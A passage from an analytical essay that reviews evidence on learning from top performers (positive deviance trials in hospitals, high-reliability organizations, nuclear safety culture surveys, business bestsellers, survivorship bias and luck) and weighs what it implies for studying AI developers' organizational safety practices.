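The trend in safety culture differed significantly between the groups because scores fell on the control wards. Scores on the programme wards hardly changed and were still lower than those on the control wards at the end. Sreeramoju and colleagues suggest that open discussion may have protected the programme wards during a stressful period for the hospital. A change in who answered the survey could also explain the decline. Only a third of invited staff on the control wards answered the first survey, against 81 per cent for the second. If the keenest people answered first, average scores would have dropped when their colleagues joined in, even if nobody had changed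 their mind. Regression to the mean could have contributed too, since the control wards happened to start with much higher scores.

Infections fell by 58 per cent on the wards with the positive deviance programme and by 42 per cent on the control wards, a difference that was not statistically significant. During the study, the hospital was also running an aggressive hand hygiene drive on all six wards under an agreement with federal regulators. Staff checked hand hygiene 23 times as often as before, and measured compliance rose from 93 to 98.5 per cent. Without the control wards, the researchers might have credited the programme with cutting infections by more than half.

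The trial does not rule out a benefit. The six wards had 255 infections in two years, fewer than two per ward per month, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The plausible range for the final rate on the programme wards ran from below zero, which is impossible, to 4.5. The rate on those wards was still falling when the study ended, whereas the rate on the control wards had dropped once and then levelled off. Sreeramoju and colleagues could not tell whether the programme explained this difference.

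### Why the two hospital trials differed

The hospital-wide drive is the best-documented reason the Dallas result was weaker than the Brazilian one. It gave the control wards a strong treatment of their own and left the programme wards little room to improve, since staff cannot double compliance of 93 per cent as they can when it is about half. A positive deviance programme may therefore add most where nobody is already working hard on the same problem.

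The programmes also had different targets. Marra and colleagues concentrated on one behaviour that a machine could count, while the Dallas staff could raise anything to do with infection, and none of their practices corresponded to a single kind of infection. The Brazilian project covered all health workers on the units. The Dallas researchers left out doctors, who moved between wards and could have carried ideas from one group to the other. This made the comparison cleaner but excluded influential members of the team. A trial with one unit in each group can also produce a large difference by chance, so the true effects in the two hospitals may have been closer than the results suggest.

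In both trials, managers or colleagues chose the positive deviants by reputation, and nobody checked whether their patients caught fewer infections. The trials therefore tested the community-led version of the method and provide no evidence about the data-driven version that Bradley and colleagues used to study heart attack care.

Larger infection projects have not settled whether positive deviance reduces infections. Becker's ASC, a trade publication, reports that in a later hand hygiene study at six Brazilian hospitals and one in Thailand, compliance rose by a third and infections associated with medical devices fell by 43.2 per cent. Infections fell by almost the same amount on the Dallas control wards, which had no positive deviance programme, though the two studies counted somewhat different infections. *Using positive deviance (PD) to reduce antibiotic resistant organisms* (Reason,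 Rykert and Gardam, 2011) describes five Canadian hospitals recruited to try the method at six sites. One site could not carry it out, largely because of a reorganization. Drug-resistant and related infections fell by 25 to 64 per cent at three sites and stayed the same at a fourth, while a fifth had an outbreak.

### Exceptionally safe wards for older people

Baxter and colleagues used hospital data to find exceptionally safe wards for older people, then looked for differences between these and slightly above-average wards. They started with 34 wards in 13 National Health Service organizations in northern England. The data came from the Safety Thermometer, a monthly record of how many patients had avoided four common kinds of harm. To count as exceptionally safe, a ward had to outperform the rest consistently for a year and by more than chance could explain. The researchers paired these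 wards with slightly above-average ones by type of hospital, local deprivation and, in most cases, the sex of the patients. Four wards of each kind took part, and 70 staff, from consultants to cleaners, joined eight discussions, each an hour long.

During these discussions, neither the staff nor the researcher knew which wards were exceptional. This reduced the risk of a halo effect, in which people praise an organization's culture because they know its results are good. The researcher also spent 10 to 20 hours on each ward and ranked the wards for safety while still blinded. Her impressions mostly matched the data.

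The study identified 14 characteristics that might explain exceptional safety. Many concern relationships, such as knowing one another, trusting one another and feeling able to ask for help. Staff on the ordinary wards talked about knowing a colleague's name so that they could get a task done, while a physiotherapist on one of the best wards said it mattered to know where a nurse was in her career and what she cared about. Some of the others, such as a stable team, extra staff and support from the managers above the ward, look more like advantages than habits. A ward that lacks these may be unable to copy them.

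Baxter and colleagues reported that the two groups of wards did not differ in safety briefings, bedside boards, handover sheets and most other tools, but a footnote to their table of tools records two explicit differences. The best wards were more likely to report having therapists based on the ward, and to report that therapists wrote in patients' medical notes. Summaries of the study usually say that the groups did not differ in their concrete safety practices. Baxter and colleagues did not count either difference as a characteristic of exceptional wards, because the hospital's management would have had to introduce these arrangements. They also thought it highly likely that some of the comparison wards had the same arrangements without mentioning them.

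This decision fits their aim of finding things a ward team could change itself. It is less helpful to a hospital manager, who could base therapists on every ward. A therapist who spends all day on one ward has more chance to get to know the nurses, so the staffing decision might be a cause of the good relationships. Baxter and colleagues also applied their rule unevenly, since they kept support from higher management on the list of 14.

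The evidence that the other tools did not differ is weak too. Staff on only six of the eight wards mentioned verbal handovers, which suggests that the table omits some of what the wards did because it did not come up in an hour's conversation. The safest conclusion is that the discussions showed no difference in most tools and a possible difference in how the hospitals deployed therapists.

The same caution applies to the 14 characteristics. The researchers were blinded when they drew up their general themes, but they knew which wards were which when they decided what set the best ones apart. For instance, staff on all eight wards talked about working across professions. This made the list because staff on the best wards were more emphatic about it and gave fuller examples, but a researcher who knows which wards are excellent may find their staff more convincing. The list would be more credible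 if a colleague who was still blinded had used it to sort the transcripts correctly into the two groups.

Some of the differences were specific steps that another hospital could copy much more easily than it could copy trust. Two of the best wards gave their therapists a place on the ward where they could write notes and answer questions. One of these wards also changed its pharmacist's hours so the pharmacist could attend the daily safety briefing, invited junior doctors to team meetings, and added introductions to the briefing. Someone checking only whether each ward held a briefing would have missed these steps.

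### The published research as a whole

The earlier review by Baxter and colleagues, which covered articles up to September 2014, shows that few studies have completed the method. Only six of its 37 articles tested hypotheses, and three of those did so only at the original site. The reviewers judged that only the survey of heart attack mortality by Bradley and colleagues truly tested its hypotheses in a larger, more representative sample. Six articles, some of which also tested hypotheses, reported spreading their findings, but most gave little detail.

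Researchers often defined positive deviants loosely. One project selected winners of national awards, another classed 40 per cent of its sample as such, and two did not identify any. The review's summary describes comparison groups as rare, but its results list them in 12 of the 22 projects. Seven projects studied only positive deviants. The average quality score was 23.3 per cent. Staff-run projects tended to score lower than those run by outside researchers, mainly because their articles omitted so much information. A low score can therefore reflect poor reporting as well as poor research.

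More publications have appeared since, but the evidence has not always improved. *Positive deviance in infection prevention and control* (2020) found 14 studies and classed all of them as before-and-after studies. Hand hygiene improved in all eight that measured it, and overall infection rates fell in four of the five that measured them. Without good controls, these improvements may partly reflect hospitals starting programmes when infections were unusually high. Researchers may also have been reluctant to write up programmes that did nothing.

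*The use of positive deviance approach to improve health service delivery*, a 2024 review of 125 articles, wrongly lists a fall in infections from 4.8 to 2.8 per 1,000 patient-days among the method's successes. Sreeramoju and colleagues reported those figures for their control wards, where nobody had used the method. The review also describes a project in which bloodstream infections fell from 2.04 to 0.75 per 100 patient-months under other measures, and then to 0.24 after staff added positive deviance. Separating the two steps is more informative than giving a single before-and-after figure, but infections were already falling steeply and might have kept falling without positive deviance.

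*Improving cancer prevention and control through implementing academic-local public health department partnerships* is the protocol for a stronger test of the data-driven version, a cluster-randomised trial, which allocates whole groups at random. The researchers plan to apply all four stages to partnerships between universities and local health departments, starting with those that do especially well or badly at putting proven cancer-prevention programmes into practice.

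### The objection that the method finds no surprises

Baxter and Lawton object that studies using the method in hospitals rarely find anything as unexpected as the shrimps in Vietnam, which most families did not feed to small children. The hospital studies report that the best teams use alcohol gel as well as soap, share goals or trust each other, which most managers would have recommended anyway. Baxter and Lawton concede that, on current evidence, the method in health care may amount to identifying good practice and the conditions that help people follow it.

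Even with this concession, the method is still useful. Hospitals have known for generations that staff should clean their hands, but knowing it has not been enough. If a few units manage to do so consistently, it is worth finding out how, even if the practice itself is old. In Dallas, nurses devised a colour code for intravenous tubing that showed which tubes to change on which day. They also showed each other how to clean a patient with severe diarrhoea without contaminating the catheter sites. Any infection guideline would state the aim of both practices, but staff had to work out how to achieve it on a busy ward.

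This defence is strongest when other research has already established that the practice works. Clean hands reduce infection even if the best wards got their results by luck, so a study only needs to find out what makes staff comply. Where nobody knows which practices prevent harm, what the best performers do is only a set of guesses until someone tests it. Few of AI developers' safety practices have independent evidence comparable to that for hand hygiene, so a study of developers would depend much more on the testing stage.

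Baxter and Lawton are less strict about testing and suggest that interviews and observation may be sufficient evidence for cultural factors such as trust, which are hard to measure in a survey. The Dallas trial is a reason to doubt this, because its programme wards had a better trend in safety culture than the control wards but no detectable advantage in infections. A better culture may be worth having for the staff's sake, but researchers cannot assume that it makes patients safer.

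The Dallas examples also raise the question of whether positive deviants are necessary. Staff worked out the colour code while talking to each other, and nobody had to find an exceptional performer first. If discussion and a sense of ownership produce most of the benefit, a hospital could skip the search for outliers. Baxter and Lawton propose comparing positive deviance with audit and feedback, in which staff receive regular figures on their own performance, or combining the two. A trial that gave some wards feedback alone and others feedback plus the practices of the best performers would show whether studying the outliers adds anything.

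## Aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants

The researchers in Dallas had 255 infections to count, but reactor meltdowns and mid-air collisions are so rare that most organizations that could have one never do. There are also few organizations to compare: the United States had only 65 nuclear power sites in 2010. A study of catastrophic AI accidents would have similarly few events and far fewer organizations. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied what they call high-reliability organizations, which seem to run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than expected. AI safety writers now draw on this work, although its evidence is much weaker than that of the heart attack studies.

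### The Berkeley studies

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started the research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. While other scholars were explaining disasters, the Berkeley group asked how organizations that could easily have had them had avoided them. As Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they studied the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. They watched people at work and talked to them, because nobody yet knew enough about these organizations to write a useful questionnaire.

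On the carriers, crew members watched each other carry out critical tasks. The ships used 20 kinds of communication device, from radios to telephones that need no outside power. Senior officers made the decisions in routine operations, but in an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made them.

Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, a management scholar, later drew five traits from research of this kind. Each can be matched with something that people do:

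- Preoccupation with failure. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* describes pilots who review a minor straying into the wrong airspace as thoroughly as most pilots would review a near-collision.
- Reluctance to simplify. When a circuit breaker trips in the cockpit, the crew assume that something is really wrong with the aircraft.
- Sensitivity to operations. Managers leave decisions to the people doing the work, but watch closely enough to step in when something is about to go wrong.
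- Commitment to resilience. Experienced staff keep training, so that they can cope with problems that nobody predicted.
- Deference to expertise. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck can abort a landing.

### How the researchers chose their cases

Bradley and colleagues ranked hospitals on a common measure before visiting any, but the Berkeley group had no such ranking. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011) reports that the group decided at the outset which organizations were highly reliable and never intended to check this against a large sample. Johnston's *What do we really know about HROs* notes that these organizations had been nearly free of error "in the researchers' view". Roberts herself acknowledges that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers choose organizations because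 they already believe they are reliable. The original studies also had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether accident-prone organizations train their staff just as continuously.

Even an excellent organization does some things that contribute nothing. Roberts retells a story, probably invented, about an army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the First World War remembered that the man in that position used to hold the horses. Roberts thinks that high-reliability organizations probably keep such obsolete practices too, and that her group would have missed them because it knew little of the organizations' history.

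The carriers may not have been unusually safe. Under an early definition by Roberts, an organization qualified as a high reliability organization if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that many hazardous activities could fail at any second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so an organization with a fatal accident every day could still qualify. The paper argues for comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and states that the rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other hazardous activities.

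That comparison is also unfair, because landing on a moving ship is exceptionally difficult. It would be fairer to compare carriers with each other, or one navy with another. Comparing the carriers with their own past would not isolate the effect of the five traits because, as Dulac and colleagues note, the ships also acquired angled flight decks, steam catapults and better landing aids over the decades.

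Roberts cites a 2007 paper by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins among the criticisms that the field has no agreed definition of a high-reliability organization. In a later paper, *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins argues that it has proved impossible to identify real examples with which to test or refine the theory. The carriers may well be excellent, but researchers count them as high-reliability organizations on the basis of reputation.

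### Accidents that culture may not prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any culture could make some technologies safe. He developed his argument after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

Perrow's normal accident theory depends on two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads rapidly to others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. In 1966, a piece of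 zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

If Perrow is right, an organization that runs such a system without accidents may just not have had its accident yet. It is hard to tell whether such an organization is safe or lucky, even with detailed records. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) collects alarming near-misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that readers can take the same near-misses as evidence of luck or of robust defences. It would help to know how many independent safeguards were still working when each incident stopped, because an incident stopped by the first of five safeguards is more reassuring than one stopped by the fifth.

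Perrow's theory also has problems with evidence. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues observe that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and that airliners rarely crash. Oil refineries and mines, which ranked lower on his chart, have had many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled a system was from how often it failed, which would make the theory circular. Hopkins argues that the theory fails to explain any real accident.

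Leveson and colleagues also think the Berkeley group misjudged its cases. In their view, air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers, and aircraft fly far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. The Berkeley researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when officers could delay or divert aircraft. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

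This is a serious objection to copying the five traits. If good design and familiar technology account for much of the record, an organization with less of either will not get the same results by adopting the carriers' habits. Dulac and colleagues contrast the carriers with the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it. At any time, over 3,000 NASA waivers allowed the shuttle to fly with potential problems unresolved.

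Some of the traits, such as freedom to act on local knowledge, could do harm in the wrong setting. A sailor who aborts a landing makes a simple, safe decision. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where people made separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without seeing how these would combine. Giving them more freedom would not have prevented that accident and could have made it more likely.

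### The high-reliability researchers' reply

La Porte rejected the idea that the two schools were rivals and presented his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's, though Perrow disagreed. Perrow also suspected that the Berkeley researchers had become too close to the people they studied. Bourrier's account offers a partial defence. Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents, many written after something had gone wrong, whereas the Berkeley group observed ordinary operations. Someone on the flight deck can see a sailor catch a mistake that will never appear in an accident report. But the Berkeley researchers arrived believing that the organizations were exceptional, and they used nothing like the blinding that Baxter and colleagues later used on hospital wards.

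Rochlin answered the complaint about definitions with a list of six criteria, published in 1993. They mostly concern the demands on an organization. Society requires it to be both safe and productive, it cannot easily trade safety for output, and it cannot risk learning by trial and error, because it might not survive the first error. Rochlin would have preferred the term "reliability-seeking", since "high reliability" suggests that someone had measured performance against a fixed standard.

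Rochlin's criteria answer the objection that the term "high-reliability organization" is vague, but they give up the claim that made these organizations interesting. An organization that seeks reliability is not a positive deviant until someone shows that it does better than others that seek it too. The criteria would be more useful for defining the whole group to study, including members with bad records. Bourrier made a small comparison within such a group, covering four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon. Staff at some plants often departed from the formal rules, while staff at others seldom did, and she traced the difference to how each plant organized its work. Her comparison shows that practices vary between plants, but it does not link those practices to accidents.

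The founders were cautious about giving advice. Rochlin wrote that making things work better was not the purpose of their research. Others have given advice more freely. Seligmann describes a review of fatal accidents in the mines and quarries of Queensland, Australia, which recommended that mining companies adopt the principles and try to become high-reliability organizations. Both Roberts and Bourrier complain that "high reliability" has become a marketing label.

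### How the nuclear industry compares its plants

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 in response to Three Mile Island. INPO reviews and rates each plant, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. Its *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) describes what it considers a good culture. The reviews resemble the community-led version of positive deviance, since people who do the same job look for good practice and take it back to their own plants. INPO keeps its reviews and ratings confidential, which may encourage candour but stops outsiders from checking whether highly rated plants have fewer failures.

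*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, from the trade association NEI, reports 20 years of steady improvement across the industry and credits the companies' culture, the government regulator, INPO and a new approach to regulation that focuses on the largest risks. These influences acted on the same plants over the same period, with no control group, so nobody can tell from the industry's overall record how much INPO contributed.

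The best comparative evidence comes from a survey of workers at 63 of the 65 American nuclear sites. An earlier review for the regulator, the NRC, had found that evidence linking culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) tried to fill this gap in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. In the summer of 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each site, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. In the final questionnaire, workers rated their agreement with 60 statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including one about feeling free to admit mistakes to a supervisor. The statements fell into nine groups, including management commitment, questioning attitude and training quality.

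Morrow and colleagues then correlated each site's average culture score with 11 performance measures in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which problems fell as culture scores rose. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
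| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Such findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Such findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses that the plant was slow to address | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
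| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Electricity output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures overlap, so the 13 results are not independent, but all of them point in the expected direction. The relationships are moderate. The squared correlations, which give the share of variation two measures have in common, range from about 7 to 20 per cent. Most of the difference between plants is therefore unrelated to their scores on this survey.

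The staff accident rate, the only measure in the table that counts injuries, was not significantly related to the overall score in either year, though it came close in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggest that it may be less relevant to a plant's culture than the other measures. It is also a weak test because accidents were so rare. The average rate was 0.1 per 200,000 hours of work, so a plant with 1,000 full-time workers would average about one accident a year, and one more or fewer would change its ranking. The data cannot show whether a better culture prevents meltdowns, because no plant had a meltdown.

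Causation could also run the other way, through a halo effect: workers may think less of a plant's culture because it has just had an emergency shutdown. The survey preceded the 2011 figures, which partly addresses this concern. But a plant with old equipment could have low morale in 2010 and breakdowns in both years, and Morrow and colleagues did not adjust the later results for earlier performance. They state that their study cannot establish causation.

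The results for particular aspects of culture are less reliable, because the nine groups of statements produced nearly 200 further correlations, some of which could have arisen by chance. In 2010, plants whose workers rated their training highly had markedly fewer emergency shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.46, but a year later the correlation was −0.09. A questioning attitude had a more consistent correlation with concerns taken to the regulator, at −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Staff who can raise a problem at work may have less need to take it to the regulator. Statements about personal responsibility were the least informative, since almost everyone at every plant agreed with them.

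Researchers would learn much less from a survey like this of AI developers. With 63 organizations, a correlation has to be about 0.25 to be statistically significant, but with the twelve developers that had published safety frameworks by December 2025, it would have to be about 0.58, which is larger than any in the table. Morrow and colleagues describe this problem in an earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, where the correlations were in the expected direction but none was significant.

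### What AI writers have taken from this research

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends several habits of high-reliability organizations to AI developers, including treating small irregularities as warnings, investigating failures without looking for someone to blame, and giving people overlapping responsibilities so that they check each other's work. It cites a 1990 publication by Roberts for the claim that such organizations can stay safe with unreliable equipment, so that claim has the same weaknesses as the Berkeley studies. Measurements from the nuclear survey give some support to encouraging staff to question and report. None of the survey's nine groups of statements was about overlapping responsibilities or deference to expertise, so the case for those still depends on reputation and reasoning.

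The paper also warns against treating safety culture as a component. It takes up the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system to install. The psychologist James Reason (1997) argued nearly the opposite, that an organization can engineer a safety culture by identifying its essential parts and assembling them. He argued that shared practices shape an organization's culture more than shared values do, and that managers can change practices.

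The sailor's right to abort a landing suggests that both are partly right. The Navy can create that right with a written rule, as Reason would expect. The rule works because everyone has agreed beforehand to obey the signal, and because in peacetime little is lost by making another attempt. An AI developer could give a junior researcher the same right over the release of a model, but if the researcher used it, the company might lose weeks of revenue and its lead over competitors. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that such an override works only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. It also cites experiments in which a person assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect on a group when the dissent was not genuine.

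The paper's most practical example comes from large internet companies. Their reliability engineers agree with management in advance on an error budget, the amount of downtime a service may have. If the service exceeds it, the engineers can delay new features, and a manager who overrules them has to account for the decision. This helps engineers resist pressure to release. The method depends on failures being frequent and easy to time, as door-to-balloon delays were. AI developers could set a similar budget for minor, common failures, but a budget for catastrophes would be useless because it would prompt action only after one had happened.

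Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also borrows selectively from aviation and nuclear power. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie argues that such a figure would not make sense for AI alignment, the problem of keeping a system's goals and behaviour acceptable, because researchers have no accident statistics and cannot yet define all the ways a system might fail. He does adopt the two industries' principle that a safety claim should have stronger evidence when failure would be worse.

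Navaie also tried to measure how common outside checking, a routine practice in those industries, is in AI alignment research. In a pilot sample of ten papers, he found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, he measured how common the practice was, which the Berkeley group never did for the habits it admired.

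## Excellent companies and hospitals with no deaths

The Berkeley researchers picked organizations they already believed were reliable, and had no common measure for checking the choice. Several business bestsellers also drew lessons from outstanding companies, but companies publish accounts and have share prices, so other researchers could check whether the chosen ones stayed outstanding. Death rates allow the same check on hospitals. In both fields much of the apparent excellence faded, for reasons that would also affect a study of AI organizations.

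### How two bestsellers chose their companies

Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, consultants at McKinsey, published *In Search of Excellence* in 1982. According to *In Search of Excellence: The Investor's Viewpoint* (Clayman, 1987), they began with companies that businesspeople, consultants, journalists and academics thought innovative and excellent, and screened these on six financial measures for 1961 to 1980, including growth and return on capital. Forty-three companies passed. Peters and Waterman used interviews, archives and press accounts to identify eight attributes that these companies seemed to share, such as a bias for action, closeness to customers and sticking to businesses they understood.

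Peters and Waterman studied no comparison companies. Jim Collins tried to correct this in *Good to Great* (2001). His team searched 1,435 large American companies for those with 15 years of share returns near the market average, followed by 15 years well above it (Rosenzweig, 2007, *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*). The later returns had to be at least three times the market's, according to Collins's summary of *Good to Great*. Eleven companies qualified. The team paired each with a comparison company in the same industry. It also added six companies that had made a similar leap but soon lost their gains, as Collins explains in *How Companies Go from Good to Great to Irrelevant*. After reading more than 6,000 articles and interviewing managers, the team concluded that great companies had humble but determined leaders, got the right people in place before choosing a direction,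 and kept a narrow focus.

Unlike Bradley and colleagues, Collins did not go on to test his conclusions on organizations outside the sample.

### What happened to the companies afterwards

Regression to the mean alone would make outstanding companies fall back and poor ones appear to recover. Clayman looked for this effect in 29 of the excellent companies. For contrast, she picked 39 "unexcellent" companies from the S&P 500 index of large American companies. These had ranked in the bottom third on all six financial measures from 1976 to 1980.

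| Average | Excellent, 1976–80 | Excellent, 1981–85 | Unexcellent, 1976–80 | Unexcellent, 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on total capital | 16.0% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Return on sales | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Annual growth in equity | 18.4% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Market value relative to book value | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Return on capital fell at 24 of the 29 excellent companies. Clayman writes in her summary that improvement was widespread among the unexcellent companies, but her figures show that more than half of them got worse on every measure except market value relative to book value. Since profitability fell in both groups, part of the excellent companies' decline probably came from the economy. The excellent companies also stayed well ahead, with the gap in return on capital narrowing only from 11.2 percentage points to 9.0, or to about 7 without one company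 that had enormous losses. Peters and Waterman had therefore identified companies with some lasting advantage, though a smaller one than their past results suggested.

Between 1981 and 1985, shares in the excellent companies beat the index by about 1 per cent a year, while shares in the unexcellent ones beat it by more than 12 per cent. Clayman chose the unexcellent companies from those still in the index when she did her study, which excluded any that had gone bankrupt or dropped out, so the 12 per cent figure is probably too high. *Excellence Revisited* (Clayman, 1994) reports that between 1988 and 1992 the financial ratios of good companies again deteriorated and those of poor ones improved, but this time the good companies' shares did better.

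Share prices already include what investors expect, so a company can remain excellent and still give poor returns if investors expected even more. This weakens some of the criticism of *Good to Great*. Klein (2008), in *Good to Great: Neither Good nor Great*, quotes two critiques. Resnick and Smunt found that only one of the 11 companies continued to outperform the market by Collins's measure. Niendorf and Beck found that the companies' long-term share returns did not differ significantly from the S&P 500 average. Both results count against Collins's claim to have found companies with sustained great returns, but a company could have kept all its management advantages and still failed both tests. Resnick and Smunt also object to how Collins chose the month in which each company's transformation began. That objection is harder to answer, because freedom to choose the starting point can make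 an ordinary run of results look like a transformation.

The admired companies did not collapse as a group either. McKinsey's *What happened to the world's "greatest" companies?* followed the companies in these two books and in *Built to Last*, an earlier book by Collins and Jerry Porras, for 15 to 20 years. An investor who bought all of them would have beaten the index by 1.7 per cent, apparently per year, but most of that margin came from Wal-Mart, Intel and Philip Morris. An individual company had a 52 per cent chance of beating the index, and twice as many did very badly as very well.

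One of Klein's readers asked whether the *Good to Great* companies had declined because they stopped following the practices Collins described. That is possible, and Collins has offered a similar defence. To test it, someone would have to measure the practices without knowing the companies' results. Otherwise, a supporter of the theory can claim that any company that declined must have abandoned the practices.

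### The halo effect and reverse causation

Rosenzweig's main objection is that the evidence about what the companies did suffers from the halo effect, because the journalists and managers who supplied it already knew how well each company had done. In 2005, *Fortune* magazine ranked the computer maker Dell the world's most admired company. Two years later its performance had slipped, and commentators blamed complacency, hubris and a reluctance to change. Rosenzweig points out that Dell's managers had known since the 1990s that their lead would not last and had moved into printers, storage and televisions.

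The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated the effect experimentally by telling some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although they had all done about equally well. Members who thought their group had succeeded remembered it as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating. Interviews with staff at an AI developer could be biased in the same way, especially just after a publicized incident or a favourable safety rating.

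Adding comparison companies does not correct for this, because articles about a great company will praise its culture and articles about its ordinary rival will be cooler. A researcher who compares the two may only be measuring how journalists write about success. Collecting more articles does not help either. Rosenzweig points out that random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but bias remains because it pushes every observation in the same direction. Collins also used some facts that opinion could not easily distort, such as how often senior managers left and how many shares directors owned, but much of his evidence came from the press and from managers' memories.

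Rosenzweig gives good reasons to distrust the evidence for the recommended practices, but the practices may still be useful. *In Search of Excellence Ten Years Later* compared 19 excellent manufacturers with 50 others and found systematic differences on 22 measured items linked to Peters and Waterman's principles. The excellent companies were also more innovative and had steadier returns. If the measurements were sound, the companies differed in more than reputation.

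Even a real difference may be a result of success rather than its cause (reverse causation). Profitable companies can afford research and training, and talented people want to work for them. This differs from the halo effect, which makes an observer see a good culture that may not exist. In AI, a developer that has had no recent crisis may have more time for long-term safety research, which would then appear to have prevented crises. Mistaking an effect for a cause can also make a useful practice look harmful. If developers hire outside auditors only after a serious incident, audits will be most common among the developers with the worst records.

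### Missing failures

Organizations that fail often disappear, along with the evidence of what they did, so studying only the rest produces survivorship bias. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that this can create false beliefs about management even among people who never read business bestsellers and only observe the organizations around them.

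Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that he had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders persisted after early setbacks and won support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, because a founder who gives up early or cannot raise money does not lose very much.

This bias exaggerates the success of risky strategies most. Suppose that 100 companies gamble on an untested product, and 20 of them triple in value while 80 go bankrupt. Another 100 companies are cautious, and each grows by 20 per cent. A researcher who studies the 120 survivors ten years later finds that the 20 that grew most all gambled. But the average gambler, including those that went bankrupt, lost 40 per cent of its value.

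A safety practice can look better or worse than it is when a comparison includes only developers that survived. If developers that skip some of their testing release models sooner, the ones that have avoided disaster so far may be the richest and most admired in the industry. A more careful developer may have run out of money and been left out, even if its testing worked.

### Luck among the winners

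Even a study that describes its winners accurately and includes the failures may have chosen organizations that were mostly lucky. *Are great companies just lucky?* (Occam's Donkey, 2009) quotes Michael Raynor, Mumtaz Ahmed and Andrew Henderson's argument that researchers who study great companies are often "simply imposing patterns on random data".

Their method appears in Henderson, Raynor and colleagues (2009), *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio?* They ranked American companies by return on assets in each year from 1966 to 2006, adjusting for industry, size and other differences, and divided each year's ranking into tenths. They then counted how often companies moved between tenths from one year to the next. A company in the top tenth had a 49 per cent chance of staying there the next year. Using these odds, they simulated the histories of more than 17,000 companies 1,000 times and checked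 whether any real company had spent more years at the top than was likely in the simulations.

Among thousands of companies, the best record can look impressive through luck alone. Few simulated companies matched the record of a company that spent four of its ten years of data in the top tenth. But so many companies had ten years of data that more than half of those with such a record would probably have been lucky. The researchers had to require all ten years in the top tenth to bring the expected share of lucky companies below 10 per cent.

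They applied this strict standard to companies praised in 11 books and studies. Of the 150 companies they could classify, 30 met it, while 82 passed a looser test that did not account for how many companies there were to choose from. Only three of 13 companies from *In Search of Excellence* met the strict standard, and none of eight from *Good to Great* did. The article reports the 30 as a share of all 228 companies the books named, rather than of the 150 classified, which makes the result look worse than it was.

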